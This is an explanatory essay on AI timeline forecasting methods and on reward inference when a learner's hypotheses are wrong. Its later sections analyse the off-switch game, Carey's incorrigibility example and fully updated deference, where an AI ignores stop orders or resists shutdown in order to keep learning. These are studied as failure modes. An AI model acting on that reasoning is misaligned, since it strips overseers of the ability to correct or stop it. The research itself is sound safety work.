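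The figure of 3.6 does not fit all of Cotra's forecast, because it puts the medium-horizon anchor at 2041 and Cotra's median was 2052. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra forecast that spending would double every two years after 2025, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Together these give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which would put the medium-horizon anchor at 2049. Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025, which may explain the higher figure. With either figure, the forecast growth was far too slow.

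Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a system with broad abilities. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier had become easy. Cotra had warned readers about this input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

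Two later calculations support this diagnosis. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Cotra's model gave a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 with conservative inputs, 18% with best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. But the headline forecast used the best guesses, treating the growth rates as known. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised this and said the model was probably overconfident. If the model had used a distribution for the growth rates, the average would have included some fast-growth futures.

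### A reserve for being too early

Cotra's 10% reserve was a catch-all only for late dates, because it covered the possibility that transformative AI needed more computation than any anchor implied. Cotra included no matching reserve for methods that needed less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Cotra partly agreed. Epoch AI reports that Cotra thought the model overestimated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles, and underestimated it by late dates, because researchers would have found other paths by then.

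Splitting the reserve between higher and lower compute requirements would have helped only a little, because the large error was in the growth rate, which the reserve didn't cover. If Cotra had moved half of the reserve (5%) to routes that need less compute than any anchor, the chance by 2036 would have risen from 18% to at most 23%, whereas the aggressive inputs raised it to 45%.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, proposed a more modest use of the model. The model leaves out factors that will certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data for some tasks, so Karnofsky used it to judge which probabilities were defensible. For transformative AI by 2036, the range was 10% to 50%. This is much wider than the difference in probability between most sets of weights, but many current forecasts are above 50%. *What Happened With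 Bio Anchors?* says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Errors in a model's inputs also affect any bound derived from it, unless whoever sets the bound allows for them separately.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Biological anchors also became one entry in a longer list. A later review by Epoch AI collected five forecasts from explicit models and five from people's overall judgement, and pooled the two groups by different methods. If source k gives an event the probability p_k and has weight w_k, the two pooled forecasts are

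$$p_{\text{linear}}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k, \qquad \frac{p_{\text{odds}}}{1-p_{\text{odds}}}=\prod_k\left(\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\right)^{w_k}.$$

With equal weights on forecasts of 1% and 50%, the average probability is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A forecast near zero therefore has much more influence when the odds are averaged, and a forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero whatever the other forecasts are. The average probability minimises the weighted sum of KL(p_k ‖ q), as in the proof that BMA gives the best available forecast. The geometric mean of the odds minimises the weighted sum of KL(q ‖ p_k), which heavily penalises giving probability to something that a source almost rules out.

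Epoch AI used the linear average for models because each starts from different assumptions. The chance of transformative AI is then the sum, over all the models, of the chance that a model's assumptions hold times the chance of transformative AI if they do. This is the BMA formula, and it requires that exactly one set of assumptions be true. Eight staff members judged how likely each model was to be essentially accurate, but Epoch AI then rescaled their answers to sum to one, which removed any probability they gave to every model being wrong.

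Epoch AI averaged the odds from the judgement-based forecasts. The forecasters had already considered many models and arguments, so their numbers were opinions to combine, not rival accounts of which only one could be true. Averaging odds is useful here because it gives the same result whether people pool the forecasts before or after seeing new evidence. If the evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds.

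| Group | Pooling method | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | Average of probabilities | 8% | 27% | 2089 |
| Five judgement-based forecasts | Average of odds | 25% | 57% | 2045 |

Most of the gap comes from the forecasts themselves. Averaging the models' probabilities for 2050 gives 29%, and averaging their odds gives 24%. Epoch AI's 27% differs slightly because the review first fitted a curve to each forecast. The averaging method affects the median more, because some models spread their probability over many centuries.

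The weights made a larger difference. The eight staff members gave biological anchors between 14% and 83% of the total weight. With the same five models, the weights of the person who favoured biological anchors most give a 41% chance by 2050, and the weights of the person who favoured it least give 16%. The staff had no outcomes they could use to settle that disagreement.

Neither method can give a probability outside the range of the forecasts it combines. The five models gave probabilities between 1% and 8% for transformative AI by 2030, so no choice of weights with either method could have raised the answer above 8%, even if all five models relied on outdated trends.

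One commenter on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* opposed this kind of averaging altogether. The commenter argued that someone who gets one date from Cotra's model and another from economic growth trends should extend the model to cover whatever it leaves out, rather than average the two dates. Davidson's extended version improved the treatment of self-improvement, but it kept an estimate of algorithmic progress that was much too low.

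### Two curves through the same points

More recent forecasts start from measurements of what AI can do. The research organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the AI completes with a given success rate. In 2025 the AI Futures Project used this measure in the timeline model behind AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

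The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, doubling every 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to steady doubling and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that second curve, the time for infinitely many doublings is

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\ \text{months}.$$

A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, even a nanosecond. Titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a few months. Titotal also found that the simulations used dates the forecasters had set by judgement, not the curve fitted to benchmark results that the write-up presented at length.

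Eli Lifland replied for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. They accepted several of the corrections, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal $500. Lifland agreed that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. But he defended modelling effects that had no data yet, and adjusting estimates by judgement, because a forecast limited to well-measured trends would leave out very important factors. He also argued that theirs was still the least bad published model.

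Titotal's criticism of the curve is convincing because 11 points can't show which curve holds beyond them, however carefully they are fitted. But the criticism applies to steady doubling too, so it supports widening the forecast rather than moving it later. Giving two curves 40% each understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out curves such as titotal's that fit just as well and imply a very different 2030.

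Forecasts also depend on judgement about how far the trend has to run. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements had shown time horizons doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for automation from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

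### Three anchors in the 2026 forecast

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project listed the disputed shape of the curve as a major weakness of relying on time horizons, and added two more methods. All three methods estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

The method that the forecasters like best uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. In their simplified version, if the present uplift is u, the uplift at full automation is U, and the excess doubles every D months, the wait is

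$$D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}\ \text{months}.$$

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give a wait of 21 months, ending in spring 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, whereas a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 4 shortens the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.04 lengthens it to 44.

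Another method uses revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder. They assume that revenue growth will soon slow, because companies can also raise revenue without improving their AI.

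Each forecaster then chooses weights for uplift, revenue and time horizon, and the project mixes the resulting forecasts. Uplift gets the most weight because the level that corresponds to full automation is clearer and the trend looks closer to exponential. These reasons are sensible, but they concern how easy each method is to interpret, and nobody has shown that uplift has predicted better than the others.

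### What agreement between the methods shows

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, noting that he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied.

To see how much the agreement is worth, divide each method's error into a part that all three share, with variance s², and a part of its own, with variance u². The variance of the error in their equally weighted average is

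$$s^2+\frac{u^2}{3}.$$

The spread between the three dates reflects only u, the error specific to each method, because a shared error moves all the dates equally. Suppose the methods share an error with a standard deviation of 24 months, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 months. The dates will usually fall within months of one another, but their average will have a standard deviation of 24.1 months. If the methods shared no error and each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 24 months, the dates would typically fall years apart, but their average would have a standard deviation of only 14 months.

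Agreement is therefore good evidence against large errors in individual models, such as a badly wrong curve for time horizons. The revenue, task-length and staff-survey data come from different sources and could have implied dates a decade apart. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is reasonable to that extent.

The methods have much in common, though. The same people chose the parameters for all of them, and the project acknowledges that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced those choices. It says the forecasters tried not to look at results beforehand, except that Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. All three methods also share a model. Each method sets the level of effective computation at which coding becomes fully automated, and the same growth projection then converts that level into a date. Biological anchors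 had the same structure. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, and *Biological Anchors* noted at the time that surveys and public forecasts pointed to similar dates, but that agreement did not reveal the error in the growth rate.

### Adjusting for errors nobody has found

The forecasters adjust the mixture's output. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and again because training data may become scarce. He does this partly because an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own forecast was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was the closer estimate. His correction is smaller this time because the new model has been tested more. Kokotajlo moves the model's date only one month earlier.

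A third forecaster thought the model's probabilities for an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to giving probability ε to a catch-all hypothesis under which automated coding arrives after 2035. Solving 0.70(1 − ε) = 0.60 gives ε = 14%, and solving 0.90(1 − ε) = 0.80 gives 11%. These values are close to the probability Cotra reserved, and they allow for error in the same direction.

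A later date may still be the right correction, because a detailed model can easily omit an obstacle. The project had recently found one such omission, the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms. But a forecaster who is unsure about unknown errors should also ask what could make the date earlier. This forecaster named higher investment than the model assumes and early signs that AI already judges which research to pursue as well as a human expert does. The project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so estimating the chance that automated coding will actually exist by 2030 requires a further allowance for regulation or other deliberate delay.

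### What forecasters can score

Forecasters can score their models' predictions of intermediate quantities, such as growth in effective computation, benchmark results, time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, even though they cannot stack the models on arrival dates.

Cotra's growth rate would have failed such a test quickly. The forecast was for effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, whereas 10.7-fold growth is 1.03 orders of magnitude. If annual growth had been measured with an error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, one year of data at the faster rate would have favoured that rate by an average of 2.8 nats, or about 16 to 1, and two years by roughly 270 to 1. Stacking the six anchors could not have used this evidence, because they all predicted nearly the same growth. The shared assumption had to be checked directly against the data, as in any predictive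 check.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on geopolitical questions).

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
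| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
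| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given the mathematical result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which earns a log score of −2.66. A forecast of 50% would have earned −0.69. But his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

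One of Todd's explanations is that he averaged two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Progress then followed the faster trend. Splitting the weight was defensible with so little data, and in this case one of the trends was roughly correct, so updating by Bayes' rule would have shifted weight towards it as more data arrived. But a point forecast halfway between the trends is a poor summary of that uncertainty, because neither trend leads there. A distribution with two peaks would have shown readers that the faster outcome was a serious possibility.

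Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, and the AI Futures Project estimates that progress has gone 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it counts and how it combines them. The group is grading its own work, though, and has excluded some older predictions. Even an independent assessment could not resolve titotal's objection, because the curves titotal compared diverge mainly after the period that can be scored so far.

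Weights based on these results would need similar caution. The questions cover the same 18 months and depend on the same surge in AI progress, so ten of them amount to far fewer than ten independent tests. If progress slows, weights chosen in this period will favour models that forecast progress that is too fast. A model can also predict benchmark scores well but be wrong about which score corresponds to full automation, a threshold that is a guess in every method.

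Forecasting skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another either. Among judgement-based forecasts, Epoch AI's staff gave the most weight, 40%, to Samotsvety's, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. Yet superforecasters, who also earned their name by forecasting well on ordinary questions, did worst in Todd's comparison. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how this success declines on other kinds. A model's success over the next few months may reveal little about its accuracy over the next five years, so the closest available test for timelines is to score forecasts made several years ahead, as Cotra's forecast of growth was.

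## Inferring what people want when no listed reward is right

In reward inference, a machine tries to work out what a person wants. It can check its hypotheses only against what the person does, because nobody can observe a want directly. The machine starts with a model of how people choose and a list of reward hypotheses, which are guesses about how much the person values each outcome. It then updates the weights on the hypotheses as the person acts.

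Most such models assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. If option c has the value r_θ(c) under reward hypothesis θ, the probability that the person picks it from a set of options C is

$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}.$$

The number β measures how closely choices follow rewards. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large β they always choose the best option.

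The inference can fail because the list omits something the person values, or because the model of the person is wrong, for example if it assumes they considered an option they never noticed. These errors can produce the same behaviour but require different fixes.

### A vase that no hypothesis mentions

Suppose a robotic wheelchair records how its user steers from the bedroom to the kitchen, and later has to choose routes itself. The fastest and smoothest route goes through a narrow hall with a vase that the user is afraid of breaking. The designers thought of speed and comfort but not of fragile objects.

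| Route | Speed | Comfort | Passes the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Living room | 2 | 1 | No |
| Patio | 1 | 2 | No |

The wheelchair has three reward hypotheses with equal priors. "Speed first" weights speed at 0.8 and comfort at 0.2, "balanced" weights each at 0.5, and "comfort first" weights speed at 0.2 and comfort at 0.8. The user's true reward puts speed first but also subtracts 5 points for passing the vase, so the hall is worth −2. In ten trips, the user takes the living room seven times and the patio three times. The table shows the scores and the resulting weights for β = 1.

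| Hypothesis | Hall | Living room | Patio | Weight, ordinary Bayes | Weight, learning rate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 70% | 49% |
| Balanced | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24% | 32% |
| Comfort first | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6% | 19% |

The wheelchair correctly learns that speed matters more than comfort, but would still drive down the hall. The hall scores 3 under every hypothesis, so no weighting of the hypotheses can change the decision. Lowering the learning rate only spreads the weights out. Stacking the hypotheses by how well they predict the user's choices puts all the weight on "speed first". Planning for the worst case also selects the hall, because its worst score is 3 and the other routes' worst score is 1.2.

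A catch-all hypothesis does little better. If the wheelchair reserves 10% of its probability for unlisted rewards, the hall loses to the living room only if it scores about 12 points lower on average under those rewards. A bare catch-all gives no reason to expect that they favor the living room over the hall.

A predictive check finds the problem. Under each hypothesis, the user would take the hall on roughly 70% of trips, and the chance of ten trips without it is at most 1 in 94,000. But the check would have missed the problem if the designers had allowed negative weights. A user who dislikes comfort would take the hall on only 9% of trips, so the hypothesis that the user dislikes comfort would pass the check. The wheelchair might then choose bumpy routes everywhere else.

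### When the missing feature is in the space

Caution works much better if the hypotheses can represent the neglected feature, even when nobody knows its value. Suppose the designers include a weight of either 0 or −5 for passing the vase, and give −5 a prior of 10%. Before the wheelchair has recorded any trips, the hall averages 2.5 and the living room 1.5, so averaging still selects the hall. But the hall's worst score is now −2, so a wheelchair that plans for the worst case avoids it. Data help too, since each trip that avoids the hall favours the −5 weight by about 3 to 1, and ten such trips favour it by more than 80,000 to 1.

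Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this kind of caution to rewards that designers write down themselves. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If w is a possible set of true weights and w̃ is the written set, the model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi},$$

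where φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot would meet, on average, if it followed the written reward in the training environment. Designers are therefore likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there.

In the test environment, Lavaland, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. No training route touches lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the written reward provides no evidence about lava's weight. The robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was under the prior. Planning for the average reward would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case in a sample of plausible weights, and it avoided the lava.

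In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. It still avoided lava, because lava's readings differed from those of other terrain and some plausible weights penalised them. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes called it a target, which discarded the information the robot needed to be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly say that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward on its list would represent the designer's wishes well.

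Worst-case planning also depends on where zero is set for each feature. Adding the same constant to a feature in every option leaves the ranking by average reward unchanged, but can change which option has the best worst case. In their tests, the best zero point was the mix of features the robot would have met in training. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold, so they suggest using its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

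### Why an uncertain machine has a reason to accept correction

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that uncertainty about rewards also gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. Their robot can take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is designed to maximise U but is uncertain of its value.

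A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting for their decision is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or shutting down. The person's decision is free information, so this follows from Good's theorem on the value of such information.

The table shows how much a robot gains by waiting if its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1. The last column assumes the person makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, whatever the stakes.

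| Standard deviation of the belief | Gain from waiting, perfect person | Gain from waiting, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.010 |

As the machine's belief narrows, it has less reason to wait for the human, and even rare human errors are enough to give it a reason not to wait. This is sensible when the belief is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the calculation uses only the machine's own belief, so the result is the same when the belief has narrowed onto a wrong reward.

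In the original wheelchair example, the wheelchair can ignore an order even if its belief has not narrowed. The three hypotheses differ on speed and comfort, but all give the hall a score of 3. If switching off is worth 0, waiting for permission gains nothing. Suppose the user shouts "stop" as the wheelchair enters the hall. By the noisy-rationality formula, each hypothesis gives that order a probability of 4.7%, so the order leaves the hypotheses' probabilities unchanged and the wheelchair keeps going. If the list also included the vase weight, with a starting probability of 10%, the same order would raise that probability to 67%. The hall's expected score would fall to about −0.4, and the wheelchair would stop.

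Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that the person is the only source of information in their game. If there are other sources, the robot may gain more by disabling its off switch, learning from those sources and then deciding for itself.

Later work weakened the result further. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the robot know things that the person does not. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the best policy for both sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, and allowing limited communication can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this kind will respect shutdown if four conditions hold, including that it knows what the person has observed and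 that the person never asks for a shutdown when none is needed.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be guaranteed to learn people's actual preferences. A machine whose list omits the vase clearly has the second problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a machine facing an imperfectly rational person will defer only if it is uncertain, but leaves open how the results depend on the machine's prior.

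### Obedience with missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measured how missing features affect obedience. In each round of the simulation, a robot had ten possible actions, each with ten features. A simulated person, who valued a weighted sum of the features, told the robot which action to take, usually a good one. The robot estimated the weights from all the orders so far and took the action that looked best.

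When the robot's list of features was right, it earned more reward than a robot that always obeyed, because it could overrule the person's mistakes. When features were missing, it disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient than a robot with the correct list, and it still learned to do as well as possible in the long run. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

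They also built a test for missing features. If a robot chooses the weights that best explain a single order, it will nearly always agree with that order, unless no weights could make the ordered action the best one. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how many of them it would have agreed with if it had chosen weights from that order alone. If it disagreed too often, it kept obeying from then on. With features missing, this robot earned more than a robot without the test, and it lost nothing in the long run when the features were complete.

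The original wheelchair would fail the test on every trip, since none of its hypotheses ranks the living room or the patio first. If the designers had allowed negative weights, it would pass every time, because the living room is the best route for someone who dislikes comfort and the patio is the best for someone who dislikes speed. Each preference explains one trip, but the two explanations conflict.

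Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the test also fails if the robot has a wrong model of its own actions. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, the person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as one. The robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders forever.

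In Carey's main example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has put a wrong sign in a robot's reward function and, independently, a 50% chance that the situation is one in which the error matters. Both happen in 5% of cases. The robot then ignores the person and causes a loss of 50 units, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 units. The other cases gain at most 2 units, so the robot is not worth using. Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because a robot with the faulty reward function would continue anyway.

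Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch raises the achievable payoff to 0.9 units, but the robot may then avoid situations where the person could press it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make it shut down when it is working properly. Carey also tried making the robot indifferent by giving it the same reward for shutting down as for continuing. This worked when avoiding the switch was slightly worse for the robot, but failed when avoiding it brought a trivial gain.

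Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally one small module that engineers can verify. The examples are simple and assume particular errors, so they do not show how common such failures would be. They do show that the off-switch result requires more than uncertainty, because the faulty robot was also uncertain but did not consider the possibility that its reward function had the wrong sign.

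### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue that the problem is more fundamental than programming errors. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that gives some probability to each of several reward functions and treats people's behaviour as evidence about which is correct.

Suppose there are three candidate rewards, all equally likely, and the AI can achieve 1 unit of value by pursuing the correct one and nothing by pursuing another. If it guesses now, it expects 1/3. If it lets people shut it down, they will pursue the correct reward less efficiently and achieve, say, 0.6, so allowing shutdown looks better than guessing. But the AI could also resist shutdown, study people until it knew which reward was correct, and then achieve close to 1. An AI that can foresee this has a reason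 to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

This would be harmless if one of the three rewards were right. If none is, the AI will learn everything it can and then pursue a wrong reward as firmly as if its designers had programmed it in. Making human behaviour uninformative doesn't solve the problem, because an AI with nothing left to learn acts on the average of the remaining hypotheses, which is also a fixed goal.

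Stuart Russell, whose research group developed the off-switch game, replied in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He objected that the argument relies on a prior that gives the true reward zero probability, and said designers should avoid such priors. He also said that "keep observing" is an action, so unless the AI is certain that people would allow it, the AI should propose it and wait, as in the original game. He added that if the closest listed reward differed so little from the true one that people got 99.9% of the achievable value, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

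Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any rule people can currently write down for learning human values would lead an AI to values far from human ones. The article's author concludes that the deciding question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

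That outcome is plausible whenever the list omits the true reward, because Bayes' rule then concentrates the weight on the wrong candidate closest to the truth. Russell's first reply is correct when the list contains the true reward, but the wheelchair's designers did not know they had left anything out. His reply about waiting protects people only if the AI thinks they might have a good reason to object.

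His 99.9% figure measures value, which is the right thing to measure, but designers cannot infer value from how similar two reward functions look. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study when a badly wrong list still leads to good choices. In their example, a learner must choose between two options and assumes that the first always gives three times as much reward as the second. If the true rewards are 20 and 18, no pair of rewards that fits this assumption comes within 8 units of both, yet the learner always picks the better option. If the true rewards are 18 and 20 instead, it always picks the worse one. A wrong reward does harm when it changes which option ranks highest, as the missing vase does.

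### When the model of the person is wrong

So far, the person's choices have followed the noisy-rationality formula and only the listed rewards have been wrong. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when the true reward is on the robot's list but the robot is wrong about which options the person had. For example, a shopper may buy an expensive packet of peanuts because they did not notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

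Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids, each with a goal and some lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path they could choose, and the robot inferred a reward from it. The researchers measured regret, which here means the value lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. This regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better guess by luck.

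| How the robot's list of options was wrong | Could the person choose the best path? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour. The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these cases, the person has only bad paths available and chooses the least bad, but the robot's list leaves out the worse paths and adds better ones. The chosen path then looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

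Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, which makes this reversal less likely. They chose most of the option sets at random, so the averages don't measure how often real people would cause such errors. In one test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The regret was 0.666, even though the robot's list contained only one path the person had not considered.

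Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to an inferred reward very far from the true one. This can happen when actions are continuous, even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, measured by KL divergence.

The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the model treats all numbers as equally likely. Under the true reward, numbers in an interval of width 10⁻¹² are actually a billion times more likely than the model predicts. The person chooses from that interval about 0.1% of the time, so the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. But if the observed number falls there, the model underestimates the evidence for the true reward by a factor of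 a billion.

Real people are unlikely to behave this way. Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for smoother behaviour. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where π* is the person's behaviour, π̃ is the model of it, and the average on the right is over the situations s that the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as the reward parameter varies. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an average squared error of at most 0.04. The result roughly requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate this condition.

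Their experiments were closer to the reassuring result. In simulated grids, they made the demonstrator too confident that it could control its movements, or too focused on immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, they used demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. In each case, the inferred reward improved as the model of the demonstrator became more accurate, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

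These results are good evidence that moderate errors about how people choose need not ruin reward inference, but they do not cover cases where the true reward is missing from the list. In the Lunar Lander tests, for example, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the true position was always among the possibilities. Even a perfect model of how the wheelchair's user chooses would not help if every reward on the list ignored the vase.

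### Telling a missing reward from a mistaken person

When no hypothesis explains what a person does, the machine needs to find out which part of its model is wrong. Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a 2020 paper on measuring when a robot's hypotheses cannot explain people's demonstrations and physical corrections.

One possible signal is the value of β that best fits the choices. In the original wheelchair example, the best-fitting β is zero under all three hypotheses, because the user's routes score worse than random choices. A wheelchair that estimated β would therefore treat the trips as noise and leave its weights unchanged. That is safer than drawing a confident conclusion from them, but the wheelchair would still take the hall. The trips are not really noise either, since a user who chose at random would avoid the hall ten times in a row only 1.7% of the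 time.

The user may instead think the hall door is locked. In that case the reward list is complete and the model of the person is wrong, because it assumes the user knew the hall was an option. The wheelchair should then take the hall, but it should stay out if the user is protecting something. The ten trips favour the locked-door explanation over the vase by only 1.15 to 1.

Telling the user that the door is open could settle the question, but more trips of the same kind would not. If the user still avoids the hall on the next three trips after being told, the evidence favours a missing reward by about 30 to 1. Those trips would not show whether the user is worried about the vase, a slippery floor or a sleeping dog. The wheelchair would have to ask the user, and its designers would have to give it a way to represent the answer.

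## Combining several learned reward models

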